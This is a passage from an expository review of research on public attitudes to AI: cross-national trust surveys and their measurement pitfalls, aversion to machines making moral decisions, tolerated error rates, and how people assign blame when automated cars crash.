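But the surveys also reached different people. In the Melbourne sample, 92% of Indians said they deliberately used AI tools at least every few months. Pew interviewed Indians face to face a few months later, and fewer than half had heard or read even a little about AI. Some people may use AI tools without knowing the term, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Gillespie and colleagues report that 87% of their Indian respondents had a university degree, as did 78% of the Nigerians and 35% of the Finns. Their samples in China, Egypt and Nigeria were also more urban than the population.

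### How a gap can appear from nothing

A small example shows how much such things can matter. Suppose that 40% of adults in country A and 40% in country B are willing to trust AI. A's online panel is a fair cross-section of its population, so a survey there finds 40%. In B, half of all adults live in cities and are online, and 55% of them trust AI. Only 25% of the other half do, which makes 40% overall. But if nine in ten members of B's panel come from the first half, the survey finds

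0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 25% = 52%.

The gap can also be widened by *response styles*, which are people's habits in using a rating scale regardless of the question. Suppose that 20% of B's panel have no view either way, and that half of them tick "somewhat willing" because it seems impolite to refuse. B's figure rises to 62%. The survey now shows a 22-point gap between two countries with identical opinions, larger than the 18-point gap between emerging and advanced economies in the Melbourne survey.

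A response style can also hide a real difference in trust. If people in country B trusted AI more but preferred the middle of any scale, many of them would tick "neither willing nor unwilling", and the survey would not count them as trusting AI. This may lower Japan's score. In Poushter and colleagues' survey, 55% of Japanese people said they were equally concerned and excited, one of the highest shares in any country. They could have a habit of choosing middle answers, or this could be what they think.

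The third problem is that a question may not mean the same thing in every language. Suppose people in countries A and B rate their willingness to rely on an AI, to share information with it and to "trust" it. The averages are 5, 5 and 5 in A but 5, 5 and 2 in B, because B's nearest word for "trust" suggests the faith one has in a close relative. The overall average is then 5 in A and 4 in B, although people in both countries are equally willing to rely on an AI and share information with it.

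A questionnaire has *measurement invariance* if people with the same attitude give the same answers whichever group they belong to. B's questionnaire lacks this property. To test for it, researchers check whether each item is related to the attitude in the same way in every country, and whether people with the same level of that attitude give the same average answer to each item whichever country they are in. If the second condition isn't met, comparing country averages can mislead.

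Gillespie and colleagues had professional translators put the questionnaire into each language and others translate it back into English. This catches wrong words, but it can't show that "trust" has the same connotations in Hungarian and Hindi. Their scales also have high Cronbach's alphas, but in the example, people's answers within B could be perfectly correlated across items and still be too low on one of them.

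### Which differences hold up

Sampling error explains little of the gap between Nigeria and Finland. With random samples of 1,000 people, either percentage would rarely be off by more than about three points.

A tendency to pick high answers doesn't explain it well either. On scales from 1 to 5, Nigerians rated the expected benefits of AI at 4.1 on average and their concern about its risks at 3.2. Finns gave 2.8 and 3.4. People who liked high numbers would have rated the risks higher too. But people who wanted to sound positive about technology, or to please the researchers, would answer as the Nigerians did.

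The sampling problem is harder to dismiss. Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for age and education, and the differences between countries and between the two groups of economies remained. This adjustment can account for a larger share of graduates in the Indian sample than in India, but not for other ways in which people who join online panels may differ from their neighbours. About 130 of the Indian respondents had no degree, but all of them were online, so we can't learn much from their answers about a farmer who has never heard of AI.

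The best-supported contrast is between India and Nigeria on one side and the United States and Australia on the other. Indians and Nigerians trusted AI more in the online survey and were much less likely to be mainly concerned in the face-to-face one. About a quarter of Indians did not answer Pew's question, but even if all of them were mainly concerned, the share of Indians who were mainly concerned would be 45%, below the 50% in the United States and 49% in Australia. This supports the claim that Indians are less worried about AI, but not the claim that three-quarters of them trust it. Only 16% were mainly excited, the same as in Japan.

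The evidence is much weaker for a general divide between emerging and advanced economies, and for the exact order of countries. For example, whether Germans trust AI less than South Koreans may depend on the question asked.

Comparing two answers from the same people is safer than comparing countries. If Nigerians add a point to every rating, the gap between their ratings of an AI's ability and its ethics stays the same. This is one reason to take seriously the finding that people everywhere think better of AI's competence than of its safety and ethics. Similarly, medical AI was the most trusted of the four uses in 42 of the 47 countries.

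### Economic hopes

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people in some countries trust AI more. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, suggest that AI offers more to people in emerging economies, relative to what they already have. For example, a program that helps with diagnosis is more useful in a district with one doctor than in one with fifty.

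Among survey respondents with experience of the AI in question, 82% in emerging economies reported benefits, compared with 65% in advanced economies. Individuals who expected more benefits also trusted AI more. In a statistical model that accounted for several influences at once, an increase of one standard deviation in expected benefits was associated with an increase of 0.23 standard deviations in trust. Ipsos similarly reports that excitement about AI seems tied to people's economic outlook.

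Hope about AI may help explain trust in it, and rich countries can be hopeful too. Stanford HAI lists Singapore, a rich country, with China, Indonesia and Thailand among the countries most hopeful about what AI will do for jobs. It is also unclear whether hope leads to trust or trust leads to hope. People may trust AI because they expect it to make them richer, but people who already like AI will probably expect more from it. A survey taken at one time can't separate these effects, and Gillespie and colleagues warn against treating their model as proof of causation.

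### Trust in government

People may worry less about AI where they trust the state to regulate it. In the Ipsos survey, 81% of Singaporeans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% of Americans, the lowest share in any country. Poushter and colleagues found that 89% of Indians and 72% of Israelis trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, but only 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks did. Indians and Israelis were also among the least concerned about AI, and Americans and Greeks among the most.

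In the Melbourne team's model, confidence in institutions had the strongest link with trust, at 0.62. The measure of confidence combines the belief that current laws make AI safe with confidence that governments, technology companies and others will use AI in the public interest. Being confident in everyone who makes or uses AI is close to trusting AI, so the link may partly reflect overlap between the two measures.

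People's trust in their country to regulate AI may also have little to do with AI. Nearly nine in ten Indians trusted India to regulate it, although fewer than half said they had heard even a little about AI. Their trust seems to reflect general approval of their country more than a view about AI. In the United States, the survey took place in March 2025, two months after a Republican president took office. There, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted the country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic.

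The OECD found that people who trust public institutions tend to be more optimistic about government use of AI, but that countries with high trust in institutions are not more optimistic than others. Both findings can hold if, for example, people in Norway and Greece who trust their government expect more of its AI than their compatriots do, while Norwegians as a whole expect no more than Greeks. Trust in government would then help explain differences in optimism within a country, but not between OECD countries.

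### Familiarity

Another possibility is that people trust AI more when they know more about it. In the Melbourne survey, half of the respondents in emerging economies had some training in AI, compared with 32% in advanced economies, and 74% thought they could use it effectively, compared with 51%. Among individuals, however, knowledge and training were only weakly linked to trust (0.11 in the same model).

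Across whole populations, by contrast, familiarity with AI is higher in richer countries. Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's income per person and the share of its adults who had heard or read a lot about AI. That share was 53% in Japan and 12% in Kenya. Stanford HAI likewise reports that population-wide AI adoption is higher in richer countries. If familiarity produced the differences in trust between countries, people in richer countries should trust AI more.

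The evidence supports this idea better within countries, where young adults and people who are online almost constantly have heard more about AI and are more often excited about it. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. These differences also suggest why online panels could make a country where many people are offline look keener on AI than it is.

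### Cultural values

Everett and colleagues describe a review of more than 500 studies from 62 countries in which average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from 47 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. The reviewers attribute such differences partly to cultural values, including *uncertainty avoidance* (how uncomfortable people are with ambiguity) and *power distance* (how readily they accept that some people have more power than others). It seems plausible that someone used to deferring to authority would question a machine's decision less.

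But countries that differ in these values also differ in wealth, politics and experience with technology, so comparing averages can't isolate the effect of culture. The averages also differ between studies. Spain came last in the review but was among the most trusting advanced economies in the Melbourne survey. The observation that people trust AI more where English is less common fits Indonesia and Thailand but not Nigeria, where English is the official language.

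*Is algorithm aversion WEIRD?* (Liu, Kirshner and Lim, 2023) reports an experiment comparing people in the United States and India. WEIRD is a common acronym for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. According to Everett and colleagues, Americans and Indians had similar levels of trust in algorithms, but for different reasons. Americans who worried that an algorithm would overlook what was distinctive about them trusted it less. Among Indians, attitudes were linked to how familiar the algorithm was.

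The similar levels are surprising given the Melbourne averages of 5.2 for India and 3.8 for the United States. The size of that gap may therefore depend on which system people judge and who takes part. Because the reasons differ, a clinic might reassure an American patient by showing that its program takes her full medical history into account, but this might do little for an Indian patient who has never come across such a program.

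### Different jobs, different fears

According to Everett and colleagues, Dong and colleagues found in *Fears about artificial intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (2024) that people feared AI more in occupations whose demands didn't match the traits they thought AI could have.

Suppose people in two countries both rate AI's capacity for warmth at 3 out of 10. People in the first country think a judge needs only a 4, while people in the second think a judge needs an 8, because they expect judges to understand the families in front of them. AI falls short by 1 point in the first country and by 5 in the second, so people in the second should fear an AI judge more, even though they rate AI's warmth the same. The order of the two countries might be reversed for doctors.

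This approach partly avoids the problem of response styles. If someone adds a point to every rating, the extra point cancels out when researchers subtract one rating from the other, but it remains in the ratings of fear. The result is also a correlation, so people who already fear AI judges may describe the job in a way that justifies their fear.

If Dong and colleagues are right, a country's ranking on a single score for trust in "AI" would depend on which jobs its people had in mind when they answered. A government planning to use AI in its courts would learn more by asking about AI judges.

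## Do people accept machines making moral decisions?

Someone can trust an AI to be accurate and still think it should not decide who goes to prison. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) tested for this kind of objection in a series of vignette experiments with American and Canadian volunteers from Mechanical Turk.

In one of them, half of the 241 participants read about CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies use for calculations and decisions. The other half read about a state committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how permissible it was for CompNet or the committee to make parole decisions. The committee scored 3.42 on average and CompNet 1.80. The difference is a Cohen's *d* of 1.61, more than twice what counts as a large effect in social psychology.

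Participants may have assumed that a computer would decide badly, so later stories included the outcome. In one, a car has hit a boy, who will probably be paralysed without surgery. The surgery has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer system decides to operate. In another, an officer or a computer orders a drone strike on a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb.

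| Decision | Outcome | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not given | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | Not given | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Surgery on Jason | He dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Surgery on Jason | He recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Drone strike | It misses the terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

Another drone experiment varied the outcome of the strike but kept the rest of the story the same. People rated the computer lower than the officer, by about as much when the strike succeeded as when it failed.

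But a good outcome doesn't remove all doubt about the machine's ability. Participants were judging whether HealthComp should make such decisions, and one successful operation with a 95% chance of survival is little evidence of how it would handle the next case. The parole story also put the computer at a disadvantage, because it described the convict's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony as important.

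### A machine that can't feel

Bigman and Gray's explanation is that people think moral decisions require a full mind and that machines don't have one. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds distinguish *agency*, the capacity to think and plan, from *experience*, the capacity to feel things such as pain and fear. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated CompNet's agency at 2.73 and the parole committee's at 3.88. They rated CompNet's experience at 1.20 and the committee's at 3.70. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) likewise reports that people see AI as driven by reason and humans by emotion.

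Bigman and Gray then estimated how much of the gap in permissibility would remain if people saw the same amount of mind in both decision-makers. For parole, the gap shrank from 1.62 points to about 0.64. In the stories where Jason died or the drone killed the children, no statistically significant gap remained.

This kind of analysis can't show causation. People who dislike the idea of a computer on the parole board may rate it low on everything, including how much of a mind it has. A better test is to change how much mind people see in the machine. Bigman and Gray had participants hear HealthComp speak either in a flat voice that said it had no emotions or in an expressive voice that said it did. The expressive voice raised its score for experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but the permissibility rating hardly changed (2.29 against 2.43, a difference that could easily be chance). They suggest that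 people find a machine with feelings unsettling, and that this cancelled out the benefit of seeming to have more of a mind. It's also possible that the increase was too small to matter, since a score of 1.95 means most people still didn't think HealthComp felt much.

The same test showed a clearer effect when the decision-maker was human. Participants found it more permissible for an officer to decide on a drone strike if the story described him as high in agency (3.27 against 2.71) or high in experience (3.24 against 2.76). So people seem to care about a decision-maker's mind. But even the officer low in experience scored well above the 1.90 that CompNet averaged in a similar experiment. Either people assume that an officer who feels little still feels more than a computer, or they object to the computer for some other reason.

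### When people prefer the machine

Research on algorithm aversion covers many decisions with no obvious moral side, such as forecasting sales, and its results conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, while Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) used a meta-analysis of 163 studies and 82,078 people to try to reconcile such findings. They propose that people prefer AI only if it seems more capable than a human and the task doesn't seem to need personal treatment. People leaned towards AI when both conditions held (*d* = 0.27) and towards humans otherwise (*d* = −0.50).

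The supplement to the paper breaks this down further. After removing eight outlying results, Qin and colleagues found these averages:

| | Little need for personal treatment | Personal treatment needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI does not seem more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

When people think a task needs personal treatment, they are therefore no more willing to accept a more capable AI than a less capable one. A patient might agree that a program reads scans better than her doctor and still want the doctor to decide how to treat her, because he knows that she lives alone and is afraid of hospitals.

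Qin and colleagues also found that how much emotion a decision involves did not help predict when people would prefer AI. This counts somewhat against the idea that people reject machines mainly because machines can't feel, although few of the pooled studies concerned life-and-death decisions.

The framework has weaknesses. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable AI seemed in each context, so the ratings may not match what participants thought. None of the studies is more recent than 2022, so they provide almost no evidence about the chatbots people use now. Results also varied so much within each group that, even where both conditions held, Qin and colleagues' estimates imply that some new studies would find people leaning towards humans.

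In another meta-analysis of similar size, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a smaller average aversion of −0.21, and they argue that aversion often depends on how researchers study it. In Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, Valenzuela reports that responses were most negative in high-stakes areas such as transport, law and social welfare, and least negative in business operations. The effects in Bigman and Gray's main comparisons, between 0.6 and 1.6, are much larger than either meta-analysis's average. People may be especially averse to machines making moral decisions, or Bigman and Gray may have picked unusually frightening examples.

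### Advising and deciding

People are more willing to let a machine advise than to let it decide. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's surgery, 64 chose Dr Jones with a recommendation from HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones alone and four chose HealthComp. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment also preferred a human who took suggestions from an AI to an AI that decided alone.

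Many people still want a human to make the final decision. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. People were generally open to AI for tasks ranging from scheduling appointments to making diagnoses, but largely didn't want it to operate without human oversight. They were split on whether AI would improve patients' health. They were much more pessimistic about its effect on relations between patients and doctors, a worry that more accurate AI would do little to address. Of those surveyed, 47% expected these relations to get worse and 10% expected them to get better.

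Giving a human the final say may not change much in practice, because a tired doctor can approve all of a machine's recommendations without checking them. Neither the 2018 experiment nor the poll measured how much independent thought people expect from the human in charge.

### Enforcing a rule

Much moral work consists of applying rules that others have already set. A clothing company that has promised not to use forced labour needs someone to check its suppliers, but that person doesn't have to decide whether forced labour is wrong. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, suggest that people may welcome AI in this role because it has no personal interest, such as a bonus, to protect.

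In the first four experiments, participants read about a company that had put either an AI or a human in charge of ethical compliance, and then said how likely they were to buy from it. They also read that breaking the rules could be profitable. People were somewhat more willing to buy running shoes from a company that used the AI (4.88 against 4.53 on a scale from 1 to 7). The difference was larger for a bank (5.24 against 4.21), on a measure that also included how appropriate the arrangement seemed. People also suspected the bank's AI of fewer ulterior motives than the human in the same role.

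The fourth experiment was meant to confirm that motives were the reason. Some participants learned that the AI or human in charge had previously put profit before ethics. If people prefer the AI because they think it has purer motives, this news should have narrowed the gap. Intentions to buy fell sharply for both, but the gap stayed about the same. Nyilasy and colleagues point out that even after the news, participants thought the human had worse motives than the AI. The result therefore gives their explanation little support, though it doesn't refute it.

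In the final experiment, 302 Americans used a slider to show whether an AI or a human would lead to more ethical outcomes at a clothing company, from 0 (full preference for the human) to 100 (full preference for the AI). The average was 46.9 when the job was to enforce existing standards and 34.5 when it was to decide what the standards should be. In explaining their answers, 35% of the people asked about enforcing standards mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those asked about setting them. About half of those asked about setting standards said that moral questions need a human, compared with a third of those asked about enforcing them.

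People were therefore more open to AI as an enforcer than as a moral decision-maker. But 46.9 is slightly on Everett's side of the midpoint, and close enough that people may have had no preference on average. This fits poorly with the paper's broader conclusion that consumers prefer AI for compliance. One possible reason is that the human in the earlier stories was a company executive, or worked in a company that tied its executives' pay to profit. Many people would prefer a machine to a manager with a bonus at stake, but might feel differently about an independent inspector.

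### Five moral qualities

The studies so far each cover a few uses of AI. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses, though 20 of these concern how people should treat an AI and raise separate issues. Each participant saw 12 uses and ticked the qualities that applied to each: risky, creates benefit, dishonest, unnatural or reduces accountability. They then rated how acceptable each use was, from 1 to 7. The table gives the average rating and the share of people who ticked each quality.

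| Use of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Less accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to launch nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94% | 8% | 38% | 62% | 64% |
| Criminal sentencing without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 20% | 39% | 50% | 62% |
| Robot surgery with no doctor present | 1.90 | 96% | 28% | 24% | 63% | 49% |
| Deciding asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 29% | 41% | 46% | 72% |
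| Driving a car with no human on board | 3.43 | 94% | 35% | 3% | 28% | 38% |
| Deciding who is eligible for benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 51% | 21% | 20% | 60% |
| Emergency department triage | 3.75 | 68% | 39% | 11% | 38% | 46% |
| Drug discovery | 4.89 | 42% | 57% | 11% | 14% | 29% |

These shares predict the ratings very well. For uses by organisations, Eriksson and colleagues fitted the equation

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64*R* + 1.05*B* − 2.27*D* − 2.62*U* − 0.99*A*,

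where the letters are the shares of people who ticked risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural and less accountable. For criminal sentencing, the result is

5.92 − 1.64(0.91) + 1.05(0.20) − 2.27(0.39) − 2.62(0.50) − 0.99(0.62) = 1.83,

almost exactly the actual rating of 1.85. An equation can fit well just because researchers tuned it to the same data, so they also predicted each of the 100 uses from an equation based on the other 99. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation in average ratings. With only risk and benefit in the equation, that fell to 69.6%.

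Risk alone doesn't explain whether people accept a machine. Nearly everyone thought that both a robot surgeon and a driverless car were risky, but they found the car much more acceptable. More than twice as many people called the surgeon unnatural as called the car unnatural.

But people may call a use of AI "unnatural" partly because they already dislike it. Someone who objects to robot surgeons, for example, will probably tick more of the bad qualities. Eriksson and colleagues tested for this by separately averaging the ticks of people who found a use acceptable and people who found it unacceptable, then giving both groups equal weight. The five qualities still accounted for 46.6% of the variation, which is a strong result for a strict test but about half the headline figure. The result also doesn't show that a hospital could make robot surgery acceptable by making it seem more natural.

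### How safe must a machine be?

Unlike Bigman and Gray's participants, those in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) said how many mistakes they would accept. They were a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany. In one question, they imagined 100 people who couldn't pay their debts, estimated how many of them a credit-scoring system would wrongly judge able to pay, and said how many such mistakes would be acceptable. Other questions covered wrongly judging people unable to pay, and programs that assess job applicants, offenders and health behaviour.

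Respondents thought that roughly one in four algorithmic decisions was wrong. The highest error rate they would accept was 14 to 21 percentage points lower, depending on the program and the type of mistake. In credit scoring, about 21 in 1,000 consumers default in a year. On average, respondents wanted the system to catch at least 20 of those 21 and wrongly flag no more than 58 of the other 979.

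Existing systems don't come close to this. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a program gives a higher risk score to a random person who goes on to default or reoffend than to one who doesn't. Guessing would achieve 0.5. COMPAS, a widely used American program for predicting reoffending, achieves 0.68, but people's estimates implied an average of 0.75. For credit scoring, their average estimate was about right (0.80 against an actual 0.81), although many individuals were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

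The German study doesn't support the idea that people hold machines to a higher standard than humans. Some respondents answered the same questions about human experts, and Rebitschek and colleagues found no consistent difference in the mistakes people expected or would accept. The respondents seem to have wanted better decisions from both experts and machines. The study didn't compare people's guesses about experts with how often experts are actually wrong.

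People can also demand near perfection in a survey without giving anything up. The question about acceptable errors didn't mention an alternative. But if a program doesn't decide about parole, a judge has to, and a program that makes more mistakes than most people would accept may still make fewer than the judge.

People probably misjudge the alternative to a self-driving car, because the alternative is often their own driving. Surveys have long found that most drivers consider themselves safer than average. Suppose the average driver has 10 crashes over a very long distance and a self-driving car has 8. A driver who thinks she would have only 5 will consider the car more dangerous than she is, even if her real number is 10. To win her over, the car would have to cut the average driver's crashes by more than half. If overconfidence is the main reason for such demands, she should be much easier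 to satisfy when the car replaces a taxi driver. If she is equally strict about the taxi, she must have some other objection to the machine.

### Moral objection or doubt about ability?

Suppose a hospital published figures showing that its program makes better decisions about risky surgery than its doctors do. The figures should win over people who oppose the program because they doubt its ability, but should make little difference to people who think a machine shouldn't make such decisions at all.

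Bigman and Gray came close to running this test. They asked 201 people to choose between Dr Jones and HealthComp for Jason's surgery. When both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% did. If two options are otherwise equal, even a slight preference for the doctor is enough to settle the choice, so the 7% figure need not mean strong opposition to HealthComp. Most people gave up their preference for the doctor when it would have meant 20 more failures in every 100 cases.

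The other 28% kept the doctor, which is hard to explain by doubts about ability unless they didn't believe the numbers. In the earlier choice, 32% wanted Dr Jones to decide without any input from HealthComp. These were different people answering different questions, with only about 100 in each group, so we can't treat three in ten as an estimate of how many people object on principle. But a sizeable minority do seem hard to persuade with better performance.

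Performance figures also have little effect unless people can compare decision-makers side by side. In another version, each participant read about only one decision-maker and was told that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. Participants then found it no more permissible for HealthComp to decide when its success rate was 95% than when it was 75%. A hospital that announced only its program's success rate might therefore conclude that the public objects on principle, even though many of the same people would choose the program if they saw it next to a doctor with a worse record.

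Any moral objection people have seems to be more to giving a machine the decision than to what it then does. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 Americans about a runaway train that will kill four miners unless someone diverts it towards one. 71.1% thought it permissible for a human repairman to divert the train, and the same share thought so for a robot. The share was 61.8% when the story mentioned that engineers had programmed the robot. In the story the robot was already at the switch, so people who would never have put it there had no way to say so.

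Bigman and Gray acknowledge that they didn't test whether the aversion is specific to moral decisions. Some of it probably isn't, because the meta-analyses show that people also tend to prefer humans for many decisions where nobody's life or liberty is at stake. To measure what morality adds, researchers would need to compare decisions that are equally difficult, and equally serious to get wrong, but differ in whether people see them as moral.

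Even then, the two explanations would be hard to separate completely. Someone who doesn't want a computer on the parole board may doubt its ability to recognise remorse. She may also think that a prisoner deserves to plead his case to someone who knows what remorse feels like. A more accurate program could resolve the first concern but not the second.

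## Whom do people blame when an AI causes harm?

People who read about an accident involving a machine blame the machine much as they would blame a person, even though it can't feel guilt or pay compensation. How much they blame it depends partly on whether a human also made a mistake. Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments about car crashes.

### A car that crashes alone

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) had 198 people each read six short stories about driving mistakes that led to crashes. Some participants read about a human driver and others about an automated car, in situations that were either simple or complex. Participants blamed the automated car more than the human driver for the same mistakes.

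A second experiment, with 317 people, added unfamiliar situations, such as having to cross the central line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle. On a scale up to 100, the average blame per story was about 73 for simple situations, 61 for unfamiliar ones and 47 for complex ones. People again blamed the machine more than the human overall, though the result for simple situations was inconclusive. The gap was small. Franklin and colleagues argue that it still matters because a slight bias could grow if journalists share it and people adopt the majority view of those around them, but their experiments didn't test this.

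Bonnefon and colleagues list several other studies with the same result. People also consider a crash more severe and less acceptable if a self-driving car caused it.

The result may depend on whom participants can blame. *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2024) describes two studies in which people blamed an automated car more than an ordinary car, but less than the ordinary car's driver. In one, automation mainly increased blame for the manufacturer and the government. Franklin and colleagues' participants rated only the driver, human or automated, so someone who held the manufacturer responsible could express this only by giving the car a high score.

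### When car and driver both fail

Many cars now share control with a human. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary cars with a main driver and a second driver who monitors the first and can intervene. Either could be a human or a machine. In one kind of story, the main driver stays on course towards a pedestrian, the second driver fails to swerve, and the pedestrian dies. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death.

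The table shows the combined ratings from the second of five experiments, on a scale up to 100. The ratings for the machine cover both the car and the company that designed it. The ratings for the human come from the statistical model in an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018).

| Who was in control | Blame for the human | Blame for the machine |
|---|---|---|
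| Machine drives, human monitors | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Human drives, machine monitors | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine drives alone | – | 75.6 |

People blamed the human more than the machine in both shared cars. They also blamed the machine much less than when it made the same mistake driving alone. Having a second driver to share the blame doesn't fully explain this drop, because in the first experiment a machine scored 68 when another machine monitored it and 57 when a human did.

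The machine lost this advantage when it alone was at fault. In another set of stories, the main driver was safely on course until the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. In the first experiment, the driver who swerved scored about 83 and the other about 19, and it made little difference which of them was human. Some studies of shared control seem to find that people blame the machine more, possibly because results depend on whether a study's stories have one culprit or two. For example, the Society for Risk Analysis, in *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, reports on a study of partly automated cars in which people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the driver.

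The preference for blaming the human was much weaker in the most representative sample. Two of the five experiments presented the crash as a realistic newspaper article. In one, with 375 people, the human's blame score was 10.7 points higher than the machine's. In the other, with 2,000 people in a sample representative of the United States, the difference was only 2.6 points, and the machine scored about 66. The human scored higher in 33 of 40 demographic subgroups, so the tendency to blame the human more seems fairly general, though its size seems to vary.

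Awad and colleagues predict that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers in such cases, and suggest that federal law should set safety standards instead. They point out that before the 1960s, American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to a car's occupants because people attributed crashes to the driver. It took new laws to make carmakers improve their designs. But a gap of 2.6 points is weak evidence about juries, which also hear expert witnesses and a judge's instructions.

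The first fatal crashes resemble the experiments. In 2016, neither a Tesla's Autopilot nor its driver braked for a lorry crossing the road, and the driver died. A rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence of it. In 2018, an Uber test car and its back-up driver both reacted too late to a pedestrian. Press coverage focused on the driver's distraction. Awad and colleagues see this as a sign that their results apply outside the laboratory, but reporters may focus on a distracted driver for reasons unrelated to how people view machines.

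### Could the driver have stopped it?

One possible explanation is that a driver with a steering wheel can override the car, so people hold her responsible for not doing so. According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, several studies have found that people shift responsibility to the car or its manufacturer if the human has no means of taking over, such as a pedal or a button.

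The same paper shows that people pay less attention to whether the driver was realistically able to take over. Its participants read about drivers who had become less alert while the automation drove, sometimes only because their minds had wandered. Participants acknowledged that these drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but didn't hold them less responsible for it.

The researcher Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because she absorbs the blame for a system she barely controls, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. An ambulance crew could easily end up in this position. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a survey of fire service staff, notes that the crew of an automated ambulance may have to treat a patient and supervise the driving at the same time. If the crash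 experiments are a guide, people might blame a paramedic who was treating a patient when the ambulance failed to brake.

### Do people expect more of a machine?

Control can't explain why people blame a machine more than a human when each drives alone. Franklin and colleagues found evidence against another possible explanation, that people expect machines to drive better and so judge their failures more harshly. Their participants thought a mistake was somewhat more likely with a machine driving than with a human (5.35 against 5.02 on average). However, they gave these ratings after reading about five crashes, so they may have started out with a better opinion of automated cars. In the earlier version of Awad and colleagues' paper, people rated human and machine drivers as about equally competent, whether they were asked before or after reading the crash story.

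One possible explanation, which Franklin and colleagues consider, is that people think a machine should meet a higher standard even if they expect it to make mistakes. Parents may similarly hold a babysitter to a stricter standard than themselves without thinking she is better with children. People who trusted automated cars more also blamed them more, which roughly fits this explanation, but trust accounted for less than 3% of the variation in blame.

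### How much of a mind?

People may also blame a machine more if it seems able to think and plan. Dawtry and Callan tested this by changing how they described the machine. In one story, a worker is repairing a conveyor belt when a metal rod goes through his shoulder. The story describes the machine moving the rod as either "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine", and everything else is the same. Each of the 145 participants read eight such stories in different settings.

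The word "robot" raised blame by 0.29 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and perceived agency by a similar amount. A second experiment gave nearly the same results and found no difference in perceived experience, so people don't seem to need to believe that a machine has feelings before they blame it. In a third experiment, Dawtry and Callan varied how sophisticated a military robot was, and people blamed the more sophisticated one more for a civilian's death. This is better evidence that perceived ability affects blame than the correlation between agency and blame in the first two experiments. But all three experiments compared machines with each other, so they don't show why people would blame a machine more than a human, who surely seems to have more of a mind than any of these machines.

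Bonnefon and colleagues say it isn't yet clear why people blame the machine more when it fails alone but the human more when both fail. Awad and colleagues mention research in which people preferred to explain an event by someone's voluntary action rather than by a physical cause. If people see a car as partly a physical cause, they may focus on the human when a human has also done something wrong, and on the car when there is nobody else to blame.

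*Intelligence brings responsibility* complicates this idea with an experiment on AI driving assistants. Participants judged how responsible a driver and an active assistant were for how a journey ended. They held the assistant much less responsible than the driver when there was a crash (*d* = 1.19), but about equally responsible when there wasn't. The driver acts just as voluntarily on a safe journey, so if people generally preferred voluntary causes, they would have given the driver more of the credit then too. People seem to look for a human to hold responsible mainly when something has gone wrong.

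### Accidents and intentions

People's reactions also depend on the kind of harm. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo and colleagues compared reactions to matched stories in which a person or a machine did the same thing. The stories covered subjects including natural disasters, policing and privacy. Bonnefon and colleagues cite the book as finding that people reacted more strongly to a crash if a machine caused it, but were less outraged by discrimination if a machine was responsible.

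Hidalgo and colleagues propose that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. A human driver who swerves to avoid a dog and hits a cyclist gets some credit for meaning well, but people judge a machine that does the same only by the cyclist's injury. When the harm may be deliberate, people judge a human more harshly than a machine because they can suspect the human of malice. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest something similar for discrimination. If this explanation is right, people are not generally harsher or more lenient towards machines, and studies of accidents are a poor guide to cases in which people suspect bad intentions.

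### Sacrificing one to save several

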